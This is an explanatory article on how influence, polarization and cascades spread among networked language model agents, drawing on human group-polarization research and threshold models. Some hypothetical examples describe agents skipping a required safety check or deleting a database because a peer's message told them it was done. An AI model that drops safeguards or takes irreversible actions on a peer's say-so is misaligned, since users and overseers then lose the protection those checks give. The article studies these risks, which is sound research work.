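# Escalation and contagion among interacting language model agents

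## How can one language model agent influence another?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. A language model agent is such a model given a task, a record of what has happened so far and some means of acting, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Developers now run many agents side by side, and the agents read what the others write. They divide up programming jobs, check each other's answers and post on social platforms. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) adds that personal assistants could come to schedule meetings and negotiate purchases with one another for their users.

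In human groups, rumours can spread, mild shared opinions can harden, and quarrels can get worse with every reply. Researchers have begun to ask whether groups of language model agents also amplify their members' leanings, errors, rule-breaking and hostility. To answer this, we first need to know what information a single agent uses when it writes.

### What an agent's context holds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, the model receives a text called its context and writes an output. Software then carries out any action the output calls for and adds the result to the context for the next pass. The context usually contains the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, documents and the message history. Its size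 is limited, so agents on long jobs also save notes to files and reload them later.

In experiments, the instructions often include a persona, a description that tells the agent who to speak as. For political questions, El and colleagues use short profiles of a person's demographics, political alignment and personality. For mathematics questions, their "persona" is a worked solution to another problem, which stands in for expertise.

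One language model agent can influence another by sending it messages or by writing to records they share. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature that allows both. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, every agent in a team has its own context and a mailbox file, and most teams also share a task list. The lead agent's conversation with the user does not carry over to the others, so they work only from the project's files, the lead's opening instructions, and whatever their teammates send or write down. A message affects the agent that receives it, while a wrong entry in a shared list can affect whichever agent reads the list next, perhaps long after the agent that wrote it has shut down.

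A message from one agent can change another agent's behavior without retraining it. Training sets a model's weights, the very large collection of numbers inside it, and these stay fixed in ordinary use. The weights determine how the model turns a context into probabilities for the next piece of text, so a different context gives different probabilities. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to delete an old database, and a colleague sends the message "I checked, the backup is complete." The agent is now more likely to delete the database, even though its weights are the same. Removing the message from the context also removes its effect, unless the agent has already repeated the claim in its notes or in a message to someone else.

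Almost anything in an agent's context can affect how other agents influence it. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) lists as factors the number of an agent's contacts, how many of them have already acted, the content under discussion, and the agent's memory of earlier interactions, persona and incentives.

Developers try to control how much authority a message carries. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how its models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions found in documents, search results and similar inputs as information, not as commands. When one Claude directs several others, its messages to them count as instructions, while their reports back count only as information. Claude Code tells the receiving agent that a message came from another Claude session and not from the user, and one agent cannot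 give consent on the user's behalf. Such rules limit obedience but cannot remove influence, because information can also give an agent a reason to act, as the colleague's report of a complete backup did.

### The loop that most simulations share

Researchers study influence in a controlled way by building small artificial populations of agents. In most of these populations, each agent forms an initial view, exchanges messages with the agents it is linked to in a network, and revises its view based on the messages it received. The cycle then repeats.

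In an experiment by El and colleagues, thirty-two agents, all running one language model under different personas, face a question with two possible answers. At the start, each agent has only its persona and the question. The software asks it to vote five times and averages the votes into an opinion between −1 and +1. The agent then writes a short message with its position and one supporting reason, which the software delivers to linked agents. Each recipient has separate inboxes for friendly and unfriendly connections. The agents vote again with the new messages in their context, and the run ends after eight rounds. In such work, an "opinion" is the position that an agent's text or vote takes, and the term doesn't imply an inner conviction.

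The details vary, and some of the variations affect what a result can mean:

- *What the agent remembers.* El and colleagues empty the inboxes every round. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, also show each agent its own previous answer, and in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) the other agents' messages go into a running dialogue history.
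- *How much it sees of the others.* The agents in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) get a random sample of up to ten posts from their neighbours. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) an agent debates with one randomly chosen neighbour at a time.
- *Arguments or a tally.* In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) the prompt only summarises which opinions the neighbours hold. An agent in that position can follow a majority, but no argument can persuade it, since it never sees one.
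- *Timing.* If all agents revise at once, two that disagree may each adopt the other's position and end up exactly as far apart as before. If they take turns, the first to move ends the disagreement.

Free text also has to be converted into numbers. Yazici and colleagues let their agents write freely about a topic such as remote work, then have a separate language model score every answer from −3 (against) to 3 (for). An error by the scoring model would look like a change of opinion, a problem that a direct vote avoids.

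### One round with three agents

In a hypothetical example, three agents, A, B and C, discuss whether a firm should let all its staff work from home. Their opinions can range from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for). A and C each exchange messages with B but not with each other. A starts at +2 and writes that staff would save an hour of travel a day. B starts at 0 and writes that it sees merit on both sides. C starts at −1 and writes that new employees learn less at home.

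The software now delivers the messages. B's context contains one argument for and one against, while A and C have each received only B's undecided message. All three agents write again.

In a real simulation the language model determines how far each opinion moves. To get numbers by hand, one can borrow the oldest and simplest rule in the field, the DeGroot model, which Yazici and colleagues use as their benchmark. Each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its own old opinion and those of its contacts:

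new opinion of *i* = Σ (weight that *i* gives to *j*) × (old opinion of *j*)

where the weights an agent gives, including the one it gives itself, add up to 1. Let every agent give 0.6 to itself and divide the other 0.4 equally among its contacts. Then:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2
- C: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6

A second round gives 0.80, 0.24 and −0.28. The distance between A and C has fallen from 3 to 1.8 to 1.08, and if the rounds continue, all three opinions settle at 0.25. In the second round, C responded to B's opinion after A had already shifted it, so A influenced C without any direct contact. The end point is below the plain average of the starting opinions, 0.33, because B's opinion counts for half of the final result and those of A and C for a quarter each. B's opinion counts for more because B has two contacts and the others have one,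 not because its arguments are better.

A language model does not compute this average. It may repeat its earlier position or write something more extreme than anything it has received, whereas under the averaging rule no agent can move beyond the most extreme opinion present at the start.

### Positions in a network

A network consists of agents and the links along which they can influence each other. An agent's degree is its number of contacts, and a hub is an agent with very many contacts. Clustering is the extent to which an agent's contacts are also contacts of one another.

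In an example network of six agents, A, B and C are all linked to one another, and C is also linked to D, E and F, which have no other links. C is the hub, with five links (a degree of 5), while A and B have a degree of 2 and D, E and F have a degree of 1. Because C is linked to every other agent, its mistakes can reach all of them in a single step. Anything that passes from D to E has to go through C, so C can stop it by refusing to pass it on. Clustering is complete around A because its only two contacts, B and C, are linked to each other. Clustering is low around C because only one of the ten possible pairs among its five contacts, A and B, is linked.

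Clustering can also make repetition weaker evidence. If agent A receives the same claim from B and C, the two reports may seem independent, but C may have taken the claim from B. This matters most for anything an agent adopts only after several of its contacts have.

If all fifteen possible links among the six agents existed, the population would be well-mixed, meaning that every agent could meet every other. Links can also run one way, as when an account follows another that does not follow it back. A part of the network where agents mostly encounter views like their own is an echo chamber.

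### Contagion, escalation and three patterns of opinion

Contagion means that an agent becomes more likely to hold a belief or do something because other agents do. If ten agents make the same mistake without having read one another's output, they share a defect, but this isn't contagion.

Escalation is a sequence in which each side's hostile or extreme act makes the other side more likely to respond with a stronger one. For example, suppose two agents are negotiating over a late delivery. One threatens to withhold payment, the other threatens to cancel the contract, and the first then announces a lawsuit. Unlike contagion, which can be plain copying, escalation requires the acts to get stronger.

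Consensus, group polarization and splitting into camps describe how a whole population's opinions are spread along a scale. Consensus means agreement, though in practice researchers accept small remaining differences. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), notes that the agreed position may be neutral, moderate or extreme.

The word "polarization" is used in two senses. In *Deliberative Trouble?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2000) describes group polarization as a shift, after discussion, towards a more extreme point in the direction the members already leaned. He calls the term somewhat misleading, because it does not mean that members move to two opposite poles. Political scientists mostly use "polarization" to mean that a population has divided into opposed clusters, and so do El and colleagues. Calling this second sense "splitting into camps"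 avoids the ambiguity.

Five agents on a scale from −5 to +5 are enough to tell the patterns apart:

| | Five opinions | Average | Average distance from zero | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Moderate consensus | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group polarization | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Splitting into camps | −4, −4, 4, 4, 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 9 |

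With group polarization, the average opinion moves from 1 to 3 and the agents draw closer together. With camps, the agents move far apart while the average stays the same. Opinions become more extreme in both cases, so a study that reports only this change does not show which one occurred. A wide spread of opinions does not prove that camps formed either, because the opinions could lie evenly along the whole scale rather than in two clusters with little between them.

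Group polarization within separate groups can split a whole population into camps. Sunstein imagines two groups that start close together, one tentatively for a proposal and the other tentatively against it. If the members of each group talk only among themselves, each group may become more extreme in its own direction, and the two end up very far apart.

These patterns arise from different reactions to a message, and Starnini and colleagues distinguish three of them. Suppose an agent at +2 receives a message at +1. Under assimilation, it moves towards the message, perhaps to +1.5. Under distancing, it moves away, perhaps to +2.5. Under directional updating, it also moves up, because the message is on the positive side of neutral and so counts as one more argument in favour. Distancing and directional updating move the agent in the same direction here, but if the message were at +2, the agent's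 own position, only directional updating would move it. Directional updating could therefore make agents that already agree push one another towards more extreme positions, an effect the averaging rule does not include.

### How a group of agents differs from a group of people

The agents in a population may all be copies of one model, as were the thirty-two agents of El and colleagues. In Claude Code, a team member runs on the lead's model by default. Copies do not always act alike, because their contexts differ and the software usually picks each piece of text partly at random, but they share the leanings they learned in training. Agreement among ten copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different backgrounds who made up their minds separately, and a message that sways one copy may well sway the rest.

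Agents are also far easier to question than people, who remember a question and may answer it differently the second time. A researcher can reset an agent's context so that nothing carries over, then put the same situation to it thousands of times, or change one detail and hold everything else fixed. Baumann and Starnini ask each question 200 times to measure how agents respond to their peers.

Testing the same agent with and without a message from a colleague can separate contagion from a defect that the agents share. For example, an agent might skip a required safety check in 30 of 1,000 runs when it works alone, and in 400 of 1,000 when its context includes a message that a colleague has skipped it. The first 30 reflect the agent's own failing, and the additional 370 are the effect of the message. Few experiments on people can separate the two so cleanly. However, the figures hold for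 a working group of agents only if the test context contained everything that agents in the group would have in theirs.

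## When do human groups become more extreme?

Psychologists study influence in groups by asking people for their opinions individually, having them discuss the question in a small group, and then asking them again. Stoner (1961), in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a master's thesis at MIT, used this procedure to test the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. His participants advised imaginary people choosing between a safe option and a risky but more attractive one. In a typical dilemma of this kind, an engineer could leave a secure job for a new firm that might fail, and participants gave the lowest chance of success at which they would advise him to go. After discussion, they accepted considerably worse odds than before.

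This "risky shift" led to many more experiments, some of which found groups moving towards caution. In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues (1969) had students repeatedly guess which of two lights would come on. One came on 60% of the time and paid 1 cent for a correct guess. The other came on 40% of the time and paid 1.5 cents, so both guesses were worth the same on average. Students guessing alone chose the rarer light 51.6% of the time, and the same students chose it 46.6% of the time once they had to decide in groups of three.

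That result is hard to explain by the simplest account of group shifts, in which nobody changes their mind and the group just votes. If each of three people favours an option with probability 0.6 and the majority decides, the group picks it with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, so voting alone exaggerates a leaning. But these students leaned very slightly towards the rarer light, and their groups leaned the other way. Zajonc and colleagues needed a more elaborate model to explain this while keeping individual preferences fixed.

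A better rule is that discussion moves a group further in whichever direction it already leaned. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, credit Myers and Arenson (1972) with showing this for Stoner's kind of dilemma. Moscovici and Zavalloni had found the same pattern in political attitudes in 1969 and named it group polarization. They had French students rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans from −3 to +3, discuss each statement until the group agreed on a rating, and then rate it again alone. *Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) reports that the average opinion of de Gaulle rose from 0.9 to about 1.2, while the average opinion of Americans fell from about −0.6 to −1.1. The shifts persisted in the private ratings after the discussion.

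Myers and Bishop (1970) grouped students with others who had similar levels of racial prejudice. After discussion, the less prejudiced groups moved from 2.9 to 3.4 on a scale from −9 to +9, and the more prejudiced groups moved more than a point in the opposite direction, to −3.0. Students who answered twice without a discussion in between did not shift.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) repeated the exercise with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from liberal Boulder and groups from conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, so the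 participants were not merely changing what they said in front of one another.

By 1995, Brauer and colleagues had counted more than 200 studies in which groups became more extreme. This happens when members already lean the same way, and the shifts are usually small relative to the response scale.

### A group can become more extreme when none of its members does

Lamm and colleagues noticed that many of these experiments measured only the group's average, which can become more extreme just because a dissenter moves toward the majority. In their example, four people hold the positions +5, +2, +1 and −2, with an average of 1.5. The dissenter moves to 0, and nobody else changes. The average rises to 2.0, so the group counts as more extreme, but the members' average distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2.0.

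They suspected that this explained much of the published effect, but it cannot explain all of it. In a second study in 1971, Myers and Bishop used only issues on which most participants clearly leaned one way, and found that individual positions became more extreme too. An older experiment by Kogan and Wallach, which did not select issues this way, found no such change. To learn whether discussion radicalizes people, researchers therefore have to track each member and report how far the most extreme ones moved.

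### New arguments, comparison with others and group identity

Myers and Lamm reviewed the field in 1976 and Isenberg did so again in 1986. Two explanations survived both reviews.

The first explanation is persuasive arguments theory. Suppose there are six arguments for a proposal and three against. Three people each know two of the arguments in favour and one against, with no overlap, so each leans mildly in favour. After they share what they know, each has six arguments for and three against. If opinions depend on the surplus of arguments on one side, everyone becomes more favourable, because their surplus has grown from one to three. If opinions depend on the proportion, they stay the same, because two thirds of the arguments each person knew were already favourable. In an experiment reported in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984), both the number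 and the persuasiveness of arguments affected the shift, and a version of the theory that only averages the arguments could not explain the effect of their number.

This process can be entirely rational. As *Making better decisions in groups* points out, someone with a weak preference who hears several new reasons for it has grounds to hold it more firmly. Problems arise when the reasons are less independent than they look. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, argue that people are "Credulous Bayesians" who give too much weight to what others tell them when those others relied on the same source, or when the group is unrepresentative.

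According to social comparison theory, groups become more extreme because many people like to hold the approved view a little more strongly than average, but underestimate how strongly others hold it. For example, a member at +2 might assume that the others are at +1. When she learns that they are also at +2, she moves to +3 to stay above the average. The others do the same, so the average rises even though nobody has offered a reason for the view.

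Researchers tested the process proposed by each theory without the other, and found that either can shift people's positions on its own. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments by Burnstein and Vinokur in which people shifted after reading new arguments without learning anyone's position. In other experiments, people shifted after seeing only the distribution of positions, with no discussion.

The theories make opposite predictions about a group in which half the members favour a proposal and half oppose it. The halves should move apart if people compare themselves with their own side, but move together if people respond to arguments, because each half hears reasons it lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 undergraduates. The halves moved together, by far more than the groups as a whole moved towards an extreme. They converged less on popular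 topics, where members had presumably already heard the other side's arguments.

This result supported the persuasive arguments explanation but did not settle the dispute. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that arguments are sufficient to produce the shift. It disputes the view of Sanders and Baron (1977) that comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments make the shift easier. Isenberg reviewed 21 published articles and concluded that the two processes work together and that the effects of arguments tend to be larger.

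The third account, self-categorization theory, came from Turner and colleagues in the 1980s. On this view people first think of themselves as members of a group, then work out which position best represents it, and then conform to that position. The most representative position is the one that is far from the rival group and close to fellow members. Turner and colleagues expressed this as a ratio:

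average distance from members of the other group ÷ average distance from members of one's own group

Suppose a group has four members at 1, 2, 3 and 4, with an average of 2.5, and a rival group is at 0. The ratio is 1.5 for the member at 2, 2.25 for the member at 3 and 2 for the member at 4. The position to conform to is therefore 3, which is a little more extreme than the average. If the rivals were at 5 instead, the position to conform to would be 2, so the same group should become more moderate. In the other two accounts, the direction a group moves doesn't depend on where its opponents stand.

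The evidence for that dependence is weak. Lamm and colleagues describe an experiment by Doise (1969) in which students rated their own school more extremely if they also had to estimate what a rival school thought of it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance and disappeared when the students answered alone again. *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas* (2007) tested the idea directly by telling some groups the position of an outside group. This did not change how far they polarized, and participants seldom thought about outsiders on their own. However, choice dilemmas are a fairly unemotional topic, and an identity effect could still exist for politics or religion.

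Brauer and colleagues found that repeatedly stating their own views can also make people more extreme, apart from what they hear from others. They formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues, and had the students meet in pairs and state their views for thirty seconds at a time. The schedule varied, almost independently, how often each student spoke about an issue and how often they heard about it. Students became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. The effect was stronger in groups whose members used one another's arguments. A second experiment confirmed this by instructing some groups to do so and others to avoid it.

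### When discussion does not polarize

Groups rarely become more extreme unless their members already lean the same way. Groups with members on both sides tend to converge, as the experiments with evenly divided groups showed. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls around mixed groups. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups with a moderator, and questions experts. Sunstein accepts that these groups do not systematically polarize, and attributes this to the briefing material.

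*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, reports on 523 American voters who deliberated for a long weekend in 2019. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart. The method changes the group's composition, information and rules of conversation together, so the study can't show which of these changes brought the parties closer.

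Balanced information can appear to polarize people if researchers measure attitude change badly. In an experiment by Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies, and both sides said afterwards that they had become more convinced. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* notes that Lord and colleagues asked only how much people thought they had changed. Later studies that measured attitudes before and after found no polarization, and if anything a slight movement towards the middle. The tone of an argument may also matter. Wippell's *What Drives Polarization* summarizes experiments in which Velez and Liu used the language model GPT-3 to write counterarguments tailored to each participant. They found that people's reactions depended on how the arguments were expressed.

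Groups can also shift in a direction that depends little on their members' initial views. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens. Juries systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that it is easier to argue for higher damages than for lower ones.

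### Do people live in echo chambers?

Sunstein's account of separate groups drifting apart applies to a whole society only if people mostly talk to their own side. *Attitudes in a Polarized World* (Repetto, 2023) describes two ways this happens. Neighbourhoods and social groups are segregated to begin with, and individuals then choose, judge and pass on information in ways that suit their existing views.

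Estimates of how many people are in echo chambers depend heavily on the measure. One method compares each user's political leaning with the average leaning of their contacts. *The Echo Chamber Effect on Social Media* (Cinelli et al., 2021) did this on several platforms and found strong clusters of like-minded users on Facebook and Twitter, but much less clustering on Reddit. Another method measures the content people see. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) found that the median American adult on Facebook got 50.4% of content from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than 75% of their content from like-minded sources.

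A third method is to measure everything a person reads and watches, since someone may follow only socialists on one platform and still see the evening news. This gives much lower estimates. A literature review for the Reuters Institute by Ross Arguedas and colleagues (2022) puts the share of the British public in partisan online news echo chambers at 6 to 8%. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 129 studies and also found that results depend on the method. Studies of who is connected to whom tend to find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of people's whole media diet tend not to. Much of the dispute is thus about what counts as an echo chamber. Like-minded clusters on particular platforms are well documented, but few people seem to be cut off from other views.

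Only experiments can settle whether the clusters change anyone's opinions. Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance. Exposure to opposing views evidently need not make people more moderate, though a stream of posts from opposing politicians is very different from Fishkin's moderated conversations.

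During the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to reduce the posts that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. They detected no effect on any of eight planned measures, including how extreme people's political views were and how much they disliked the other party, and could rule out all but small effects. In a companion study, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking of posts with a chronological feed. This changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but again had no detectable effect on polarization.

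Critics have since noted that Meta was running emergency measures against unreliable news during part of that period, so the ordinary ranking may have shown users less of it than usual. It is also hard to infer the effects of years of exposure from three months in a bitter campaign. Still, a strong and fast echo-chamber effect should have shown up in samples of this size.

Hostile content may affect people more strongly than like-minded content. Piccardi and colleagues raised or lowered the amount of hostile content in volunteers' X feeds for ten days (*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, 2025). Feelings towards the other party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale. In a laboratory setting, Donkers and Ziegler placed 122 people in a simulated network of language model agents (*Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent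 Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, 2025). People in the polarized versions perceived more emotion, were more aware of group identities, and expressed less uncertainty.

### Emotional contagion on Facebook

*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on the spread of emotion. The researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for one week in 2012. For some users they left out a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others a share of those that contained negative words. They then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

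Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the drop was only one word in a thousand. The standardized effect, which is the difference between the groups divided by the spread among individuals, was 0.02. If word use followed a bell curve, a random user who saw fewer positive posts would write less positively than a random user from the control group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Removing negative posts had an effect of similar size in the other direction.

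With so many users, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that the users' emotions changed, since people may match the tone of what they have just read without feeling any different. The experiment also caused an outcry because the users had not knowingly agreed to take part, and the journal published an expression of concern.

### Predictions for agents

Each account of human polarization implies something different about groups of language model agents.

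| Account | Agents should become more extreme when | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | messages contain reasons that the recipient lacked | equally large shifts when agents see only a tally of positions |
| Comparison with others | they learn that their peers hold the same view at least as strongly | no shift from a tally without reasons |
| Group identity | their personas name a group, and a rival group stands on the other side | no change when the rival's position changes |
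| Dissenters giving in | the group starts with a minority on the other side | equally large shifts in groups that start unanimous |
| Repeated expression | they restate their own view, even with no peers | no shift in an agent that only rereads and rewrites its own answers |

The argument account predicts that discussion should move copies of one model less than it moves people, because the copies learned from the same training data and should have few arguments that are new to one another. Giving each copy different documents should restore the effect. But agents may, like the people Glaeser and Sunstein describe, treat ten versions of one argument as ten separate arguments, in which case copies would polarize easily. An experiment could distinguish the two possibilities by sending an agent either ten different arguments or one argument in ten wordings.

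The jury results suggest also checking the direction of any shift. If training has made arguments on one side of an issue easier for a model to write, a group of its copies could drift toward that side after starting out neutral, or even leaning slightly the other way.

Predictions from the comparison and identity theories are less certain, because these theories rest on human motives such as wanting to look good. A model trained on human writing might reproduce the pattern without the motive, or might not reproduce it at all. The Facebook experiment suggests that agents will pick up some of the tone of the messages they read. Its effect was tiny, but the effect on agents could be larger, because a single message may make up a large part of an agent's context, while Facebook users saw the altered posts among many others and could ignore them.

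## What decides whether something spreads through a network?

How far a belief or habit spreads through a population depends on how each member reacts to messages and on who is linked to whom, so knowing exactly how one agent reacts is not enough to predict it. Researchers have studied this spread with simple mathematical models, mostly designed with people in mind.

### Why two nearly identical crowds can behave differently

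Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts alone by breaking a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

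If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Someone who saw only the outcomes would probably conclude that the first crowd was full of radicals and the second contained a single troublemaker. Granovetter argues that we can't safely infer what individuals are like from what their group did.

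The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for everyone to join: for every whole number L from 0 to one less than the group's size, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. In the second crowd, this fails at L = 1 because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

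Sudden changes of outcome also occur in less contrived crowds. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increases to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 just past that point.

Chance also matters, because crowds drawn from the same population can behave differently. Suppose a city's population has the evenly spaced thresholds of the first crowd, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of them will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. About 14% more will contain exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. At most one person therefore riots in about half of the crowds.

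In these examples people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko instead let the probability of joining rise smoothly as the number of participants approaches a person's threshold, and allowed people to drop out again. On average, people did the opposite of what their threshold required about 3% of the time. This randomness made the group more predictable. With thresholds around 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, only a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly, but all of them did with the added randomness, because somebody eventually joined early and filled the gap between thresholds. Groups of ten remained unpredictable, since they have larger gaps and fewer people who might fill them.

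Language model agents usually choose their words partly at random, so the second result probably describes them better. A large population of agents may not stay safe for long even if none of them is inclined to act second. Randomness can even lead someone to riot first, which Macy and Evtushenko call "spontaneous instigation".

### Networks can be too sparse or too dense

Everyone in the square can see everyone else, but people pay more attention to some than to others. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people are rioting, including 15 of the person's 20 friends. If each friend counts twice as much as a stranger, 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, seem to be rioting, so the person joins.

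*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) models people who see only their own contacts. Each person adopts something once a certain share of their contacts has adopted it. A single adopter can therefore start a cascade only through people who need just one adopting contact, whom Watts calls vulnerable. If the threshold is 18%, a person with five contacts is vulnerable because one contact is 20% of the total, but a person with six is not, because one contact is less than 17%.

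Whether a large cascade is possible depends on whether the vulnerable people are sufficiently connected to one another. Let pₖ be the share of people with k contacts, ρₖ the probability that such a person is vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. If we follow a random link, the person at its end has k contacts with probability k × pₖ / z, because people with more contacts are at the end of more links. If that person is vulnerable, the cascade can continue along the other k − 1 links. On average, each link must lead to more than one new link in this way:

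Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ / z > 1

This is Watts's cascade condition. For a network in which links form purely at random and everyone has a threshold of 0.18, the left side comes to:

| Average number of contacts | New links per link followed | Can one adopter start a large cascade? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 1.94 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.34 | No |

Large cascades are possible when the average number of contacts is between about 1 and 5.8. Below this range, the network consists of small separate pieces, so a cascade runs out of people to reach. Above it, most people have so many contacts that a single adopter is too small a share of them to make the person adopt.

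The risk is harder to see near the upper limit. Just below it, almost every disturbance dies out immediately, but a rare one spreads to nearly the whole network because the network is so well connected. In one set of 1,000 simulated trials near the limit, Watts saw one large cascade, which covered the whole network. A long record of small, harmless disturbances is therefore weak evidence that such a network is safe.

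Networks in which a few hubs have many contacts and most people have few tend to be less vulnerable to a disturbance that starts with a random person, but not to one that starts at a hub. Near either limit, the probability of a large cascade is roughly proportional to the starting person's number of contacts, so a hub with 40 contacts is about ten times as likely to set one off as someone with four.

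Dense networks block cascades in this model only because each person adopts once a certain share of their contacts have, so every contact who has not adopted raises the number of adopters needed. If people instead need a fixed number of adopting contacts and ignore the rest, extra links can only help the cascade. Baumann and Starnini found that neither assumption exactly fits language model agents.

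### When repetition helps and when it wastes effort

One carrier is usually enough to give a person a cold, but a person may want to hear a strange story from several people before believing it. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call the first kind of spread a simple contagion and the second a complex contagion. The distinction depends on how many different sources are needed, not how many exposures. If a person has a 10% chance of catching a disease each time they meet a carrier, their chance of catching it over five meetings is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is still a simple contagion because all five meetings can be with the same carrier.

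Centola and Macy suggest several reasons why people might need more than one source. Some acts, such as joining a strike, are less risky when others take part. A claim becomes more credible when several people confirm it, and an unusual practice looks more legitimate when several people have adopted it. Excitement also builds when people gather.

The two types of contagion spread best through different networks. For example, people might form a large ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. If a person can catch something from a single source, one long link across the ring helps it spread by letting it start a second outbreak far from the first.

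Now suppose that people need two adopting contacts. If two people next to each other have adopted, the next person along is linked to both and adopts as well, so the contagion moves steadily around the ring. The long link is useless by itself, since the person at the far end has only one adopting contact. A working shortcut takes three links: two to convince the first person on the far side, and a third so that this person's neighbour also has two adopting contacts. If people need *a* adopting contacts, the number of links required is:

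a + (a − 1) + … + 1 = a(a + 1) / 2

That makes six links for a threshold of three and ten for a threshold of four. In Centola and Macy's model, each new long link also replaces a local one, so randomly rewiring the ring is more likely to break the local chain than to build a usable shortcut.

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested this on 1,528 people who had joined an online health community. He assigned each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and emailed them whenever one of their buddies registered for a particular health forum. Each of six trials compared a clustered network, in which a person's buddies were often each other's buddies too, with a random one. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. People were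 significantly more likely to register after emails about two buddies than about one, and a third added a little more.

Later research has shown that this advantage of clustering depends on rather special conditions. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) simulates people who adopt with probability p₁ at each exposure until they have met enough adopters, and with a higher probability p₂ after that. Clustering gives people more reinforcement, but it also wastes exposures on people who have already adopted, while random links keep reaching new people.

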